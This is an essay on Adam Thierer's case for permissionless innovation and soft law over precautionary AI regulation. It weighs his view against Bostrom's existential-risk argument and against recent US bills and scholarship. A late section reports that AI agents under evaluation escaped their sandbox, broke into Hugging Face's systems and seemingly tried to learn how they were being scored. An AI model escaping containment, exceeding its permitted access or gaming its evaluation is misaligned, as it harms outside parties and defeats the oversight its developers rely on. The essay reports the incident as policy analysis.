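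Thierer has also come to put more weight on soft law, meaning informal rules, norms and agreements that guide conduct without being legally binding. He argues that legislation can't keep up with technology and that people disagree too much about what counts as harm, so officials, companies and other interested groups negotiate best practices and codes of conduct instead. By his account, the Obama administration mostly handled driverless cars, drones, facial recognition and many other technologies this way. He accepts that people on both sides will question whether such arrangements are transparent, accountable and enforceable, but defends them as the least bad system available.

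Soft law spans the middle of the continuum, where self-regulation counts as resiliency and industry guidance as anticipatory regulation. The two can be hard to tell apart. Thierer approves of American wireless companies' agreement to alert customers who were about to exceed their monthly allowances, but concedes that it wasn't "entirely voluntary." Regulators had hinted that they might impose a rule. Marchant and Stevens cite several studies of voluntary programs in which the threat of regulation was a key factor in success. Soft law may therefore work best when regulators could credibly impose hard law instead.

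### The exceptions

In the 2013 article, Thierer allows anticipatory regulation and even prohibition in limited circumstances, where there is "evidence of clear harm or market failure." He sets out a fuller test in the 2016 edition of his book, writing that the threat of "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm" could require "at least a light version of the precautionary principle." He contrasts the harms that might justify precaution with those that generally don't, and adds probability to the list.

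| Precaution might make sense | Precaution generally doesn't make sense |
|---|---|
| Highly probable | Highly improbable |
| Tangible (physical) | Intangible (psychic) |
| Immediate | Distant, or on an unclear timeline |
| Irreversible | Reversible or changeable |
| Catastrophic | Mundane or trivial |

Thierer doesn't make clear whether a harm has to meet every condition. He first refers to worst cases that "meet those criteria," which suggests that it does, but three pages later he writes of "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic outcomes," as if one might be enough. Requiring every condition would exclude asbestos, because the diseases it causes appear decades later, while requiring only one would include even a minor injury if it were immediate. He probably wants policymakers to weigh the conditions together, but he doesn't say how much a catastrophic harm should count if it is also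 distant or improbable.

Thierer requires advocates of a precaution to support it with a benefit-cost analysis that compares the alternatives, including no regulation. Elsewhere in the book, he asks for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm" before policymakers restrict a technology. That is stricter than his test for exceptions, under which a threat can be enough. For an irreversible catastrophe, only the milder standard makes sense, because there would be no evidence of actual harm until the catastrophe happened.

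Thierer also finds it easier to justify prudence about human cloning and genetic experimentation, because they raise questions about what it means to be human. Many of those worries are intangible and distant, so they would fail at least two of his conditions. He seems to recognize that a harm can matter a great deal without being physical or immediate.

### Means and ends

In *Permissionless Innovation – The Confusion of Means and Ends*, an essay for the Federmann Cyber Security Center at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Yuval Goldfus questions what innovation is for. Goldfus concedes that Thierer treats innovation as a means to economic growth and higher living standards, not as an end in itself, but replies that these are also only means, and that the end is a happy and flourishing life. Companies that track everything people do online may add to growth without making anyone's life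 better.

Thierer does claim that permissionless innovation will make people healthier and happier as well as richer. He also argues that a wise ethical principle doesn't necessarily make a wise law. This second reply is stronger, because even if Goldfus is right about the good life, officials may not know how to bring it about. But Thierer's rules favor some ends over others. His test gives little weight to psychic harms, and the Federal Trade Commission ordinarily leaves emotional harms out of its unfairness cases. If the main effect of constant tracking is to make people anxious, they may get no protection beforehand and no remedy afterward.

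Goldfus and Thierer agree that law lags behind technology, but they draw opposite conclusions. Goldfus would accept slower innovation so that people have time to study the effects, which often aren't apparent at first. Thierer would have lawmakers write fewer rules and let them expire sooner. Which of them is right depends on how much damage people can do before the law catches up, and how much of it they can undo.

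## Applying the argument to AI risk

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) addresses the fear that AI could destroy humanity and still recommends permissionless innovation as the default. Some legal scholars had proposed treating AI systems as unlawful until their developers showed them to be harmless. Thierer replies that such restrictions prevent learning through trial and error, which is Wildavsky's argument, though the study doesn't name him.

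Thierer argues mainly against Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Thierer thought Bostrom had done the most important work on AI and existential risk.

### Bostrom's objection

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable. The thinning of the ozone layer is global, but people can recover from it or cope with it. An existential risk is global and terminal, because it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." One of his examples is a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

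People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and earthquakes because these happened many times and left survivors who could do better, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. Bostrom therefore concludes, in a line Thierer quotes, that "[o]ur approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error." Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice does not answer this objection, because it lets parts of a system fail so that the whole can learn, which requires the whole to survive.

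Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to act on their best estimate. Physicists could only settle the question by working out the answer beforehand, not by trial and error.

The same example raises a problem for Bostrom. If a slight subjective probability is enough to make something an existential risk, anyone with a good imagination can find one in almost any technology, and Wildavsky's complaint about endless hypothetical dangers applies. Bostrom deals with this by ranking dangers by probability and dropping those that seem too unlikely, such as supernovae. But probability estimates for a new technology may be little better than guesses.

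Thierer reports that Bostrom favors "limited curtailments" and differential technological development, under which governments would slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Bostrom doesn't want to halt technology in general, which he considers unrealistic. Thierer is right that ruling out trial and error for some risks doesn't make the precautionary principle the best default for everything else.

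### Thierer's replies

Leaving aside its ordinary drawbacks, a precaution against existential risk is worth having if *p* − *q* is greater than *r*, where *p* is the chance of an unrecoverable disaster without the precaution, *q* is the chance with it, and *r* is the chance that the precaution itself leads to some other unrecoverable disaster. Thierer doesn't put it this way, but this comparison helps to show what each of his replies does.

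Thierer first complains that people use the word "existential" too loosely, for instance about social media. He would keep it for threats to humanity's continued existence, since constant alarm makes people ignore real threats. His complaint is a fair reason to think *p* is close to zero for social media. It doesn't weaken Bostrom's case, because Bostrom defines the term carefully.

The study then turns to lethal autonomous weapons, or "killer robots," to move from the theoretical to the practical. This makes Thierer's task easier, because such weapons could kill enormous numbers of people but in most cases would leave survivors who could learn from the failure. He calls superintelligence a "far more open-ended and ambitious challenge" for regulators, and says much less about what it might do.

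He next replies that rival countries will ignore bans and pauses. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and immediately began developing them in secret. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty banning land mines. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. On the same day the British government announced an AI plan to "turbocharge growth."

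If rivals carry on, *q* is hardly lower than *p*, and a country that stops may become vulnerable to one that doesn't. Some of the historical record counts against Thierer's position. He reports that the world's nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, and he partly credits international efforts. But he notes that bombs are extremely expensive to make, while software costs almost nothing to copy.

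This reply changes the question from whether precaution is warranted to whether it is feasible. Thierer says openly that the study considers how practical global controls are and whether they could create bigger existential risks of their own. Neither question is about how likely AI is to cause a disaster nobody can recover from. Feasibility matters, since a precaution that can't work isn't worth adopting. But if *p* is large and a worldwide ban is impossible, the sensible response is to look for feasible precautions, and the case for permissionless innovation is no stronger than before.

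Thierer also doubts that it is feasible to control "compute," the processing power needed to train and run AI. He quotes Villasenor, who points out that uranium and centrifuges are hard to get and have few uses, while data and processors are everywhere and have countless uses. Thierer weakens the point somewhat by accepting a role for narrow export controls and describing American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. If officials can keep some chips from a rival, they can presumably track some at home, although Thierer expects other sellers to fill the gap.

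Thierer's argument against surveillance holds even under Bostrom's own definition of existential risk. Bostrom has discussed a worldwide system for watching what people do and stopping anyone about to cause mass destruction. Thierer quotes an analyst's reply that "[g]lobal totalitarianism is its own existential risk." Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, which implies that a permanent one would not be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surveillance cut the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 3 percent but carried a 4 percent chance of permanent tyranny. It would then add more existential risk than it removed. The same reasoning is only a weak objection to testing a model before its release, because the risk that testing would lead to permanent tyranny is tiny.

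Finally, Thierer argues that the remedy for technological risk is often more technology, and that blocking AI would deprive people of tools against other dangers. This argument also bears on *r*, and Bostrom partly agrees, since he wants to speed up protective technologies. They differ over timing. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The vaccine helped, but not enough. After an ordinary disaster, people can improve the vaccine.

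Thierer ends with Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would probably end before the century did unless a single government held all the major weapons. No such government emerged, and humanity survived. The example is a useful warning against confident forecasts of doom, but it is weak evidence about the odds of extinction, because nobody would be around to cite it if humanity had died out. Governments also took precautions during those years, including the arms treaties that Thierer describes.

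### Exceptions and alternatives

Thierer makes two notable exceptions for AI. He writes that "some degree" of precautionary regulation may be necessary for lethal autonomous weapons, whose dangers he calls tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. He says precaution may also be necessary for pervasive automated policing that uses facial recognition.

The policing exception is surprising because the main harms in policing are to liberty and privacy, which Thierer usually leaves to remedies after the fact. The study's wording may explain the exception. It lists much the same conditions as Thierer's 2016 book but joins them with "or," as though meeting one could be enough. If so, superintelligence ought to qualify whenever the feared outcome is both irreversible and catastrophic, however distant, but Thierer doesn't draw that conclusion. His exceptions are for uses that people already understand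 fairly well, which is also where Wildavsky would have chosen anticipation.

Thierer recommends constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies instead of global regulation. He admits that this sounds like a cliché, but points to the direct line between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He also wants soft law, including the voluntary AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Small groups of countries could make progress where the United Nations can't, and a new international body might set standards or certify careful developers.

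Thierer's model for much of this is the Internet, whose engineers worked by "running code and rough consensus," fixing the system as they went. That worked well because almost every mistake could be fixed. Another of his models, the International Atomic Energy Agency, is harder to reconcile with the rest of the study because he also uses the agency's trouble tracking uranium in Libya and monitoring Iran as evidence that global controls fail. The agency's inspectors also rely on binding agreements, which soft law by definition does not provide.

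Communication would still help with a problem that Thierer takes seriously, which is that developers and governments race partly because they don't know what their rivals are doing. Better information might make them readier to slow down, but communication reduces the risk only if somebody is then willing to stop.

### His positions in 2025 and 2026

Thierer's running list of his AI writing shows that he has given much of his attention to American legislation. In January 2025 he and Keegan McBride published "The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties," and in February he testified against an AI bill in Connecticut. In April he submitted comments on a "learning period" moratorium on AI regulation. The name suits his theory, since lawmakers would wait and learn before acting. But a moratorium also stops them from experimenting with rules, so by his own reasoning nobody would find out which ones work.

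Thierer could reply that a badly written state law isn't a contained experiment, because it burdens companies all over the country. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), he similarly predicts that a growing "patchwork" of state laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing will be confusing and costly, especially for small firms. The harms these laws address are mostly reversible, so the case for trial and error is much stronger here than against Bostrom.

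In September 2026, Thierer faced a proposal aimed at the most extreme AI risks when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a new bill. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

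Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They object to its prison sentences of up to 20 years and its new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and warn of damage to growth, national security and free speech. They cite a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032. They also argue that the bill contradicts Sanders' earlier plans to fund public programs from AI profits, because a pause would shrink those profits. They suggest that the bill's real purpose may be government control.

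The costs they describe are serious, but a large investment isn't evidence that the product is safe, and a bad motive wouldn't show that the danger is imaginary. Thierer's 2023 complaint about loose language is a better argument against this bill than it was against Bostrom. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," and includes systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

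That could cover products already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The bill also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity," which is much closer to what Bostrom fears. Thierer would find it harder to dismiss a bill limited to that clause, though regulators would still need a way to test for the capability without releasing it.

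Some of Thierer's coauthors write about the most capable systems in less familiar terms. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026), who had joined Thierer in criticizing Colorado's AI law, welcomes the collapse of the old division between people who want rapid deployment and people who want extensive testing first. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) discusses a post by Dean Ball, another of Thierer's coauthors, that considers both the strong case against broad ex ante rules and the problem of highly capable systems. Stout would ask where a risk arises and whether a proposed rule targets that point. This approach leaves more room for narrow precautions than a general presumption against precaution would.

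Thierer's announced book on Wildavsky and AI had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. Reason's author page, *Adam Thierer*, then credited him only with *Permissionless Innovation* and *Evasive Entrepreneurs*. Neither his midterm forecast nor the 2023 study mentions Wildavsky. An American Enterprise Institute article (2024) uses Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* to argue against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. The article objects to the belief that a government committee could choose the right safety measures.

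### Paying for resilience

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) share Thierer's distrust of prediction but want the government to do much more. They reject both the strict precautionary principle and attempts to regulate AI by forecasting its development, citing a 1992 American law on home audio taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. They want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, secure testing, access to information and flexible legal powers. They argue that if AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a 5 percent chance that a measure helps would justify its cost.

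Winter and Bullock describe Thierer's position as letting the market handle AI, and say that support for this view usually depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful. Nobody would leave the ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, including Thierer, who accepts that governments may prohibit uranium. The disagreement is about when governments should begin to act. Winter and Bullock think it takes years to build a competent agency, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will probably be too late.

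Their proposal is closer to Wildavsky's idea of resilience than Thierer's list of labels, lessons and voluntary standards is, because it builds general capacity. It still doesn't fully answer Bostrom, since even a well-staffed agency that can act on a warning can't respond to a disaster that leaves no survivors. Winter and Bullock reply to the argument from catastrophe that AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

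The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favor resilience and want government to invest heavily in it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of AI methods from product development and from diffusion, the spread of AI use through society. They argue that diffusion is slow in safety-critical areas. If they are right, people will have time to discover many faults before hospitals or power grids depend on the technology. This gives Thierer's argument a reason specific to AI for expecting errors to stay small, which it badly needs. Slow diffusion offers less protection against a system that does damage before anyone has adopted it.

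### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI (2026), an institute that studies AI law, reports that Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures that summer. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the break-in in August 2026 and found, in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration," that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

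Someone who agrees with Thierer can see this failure as an example of trial and error working. It came to light while the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, a kind of trial meant to reveal failures. Outside investigators studied it, OpenAI called it a "warning shot," and developers could improve their sandboxes. A rule forbidding tests until someone had proved them safe might have left the problem undiscovered.

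A follower of Bostrom would point out that the sandbox was meant to keep the error small and failed. The harm also fell on a company that wasn't running the experiment, which was Short's complaint about the rule of sacrifice. Slow diffusion offered no protection, because the agents did the damage during a test. Surviving this escape is also weak evidence of what would happen if a far more capable system got out in the same way.

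Learning from errors also depends on people hearing about them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the European duty to report AI incidents, and suggests that American state laws may also be ill-equipped to handle these incidents. It warns of underreporting, citing two incidents that became known only later, one involving RubyGems in May 2026 and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Thierer generally prefers voluntary disclosure, but a duty to report accidents is a very mild form of regulation. It doesn't require forecasting or stop anyone from experimenting, and it gives others the information that trial and error is supposed to produce.

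California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards ("California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards," Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Thierer prefers this sort of ex post remedy to licensing. If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to contain their agents.

The word "foreseeable" conflicts with his theory, however. Thierer's case against precaution starts from the claim that nobody can foresee how a new technology will turn out. If nobody could have foreseen this break-in, it would be hard to blame OpenAI for failing to prevent it. If a court decides that OpenAI should have foreseen it, a regulator might have foreseen it too. Thierer can reply that courts only ask whether a company should have expected the general kind of harm, which is much easier than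 predicting a technology's whole future, but a rule requiring secure sandboxes would need no more foresight than that.

The lawsuit also shows how slow a remedy after the fact can be. California filed it about four months after the break-in, and by then OpenAI had released Astra.
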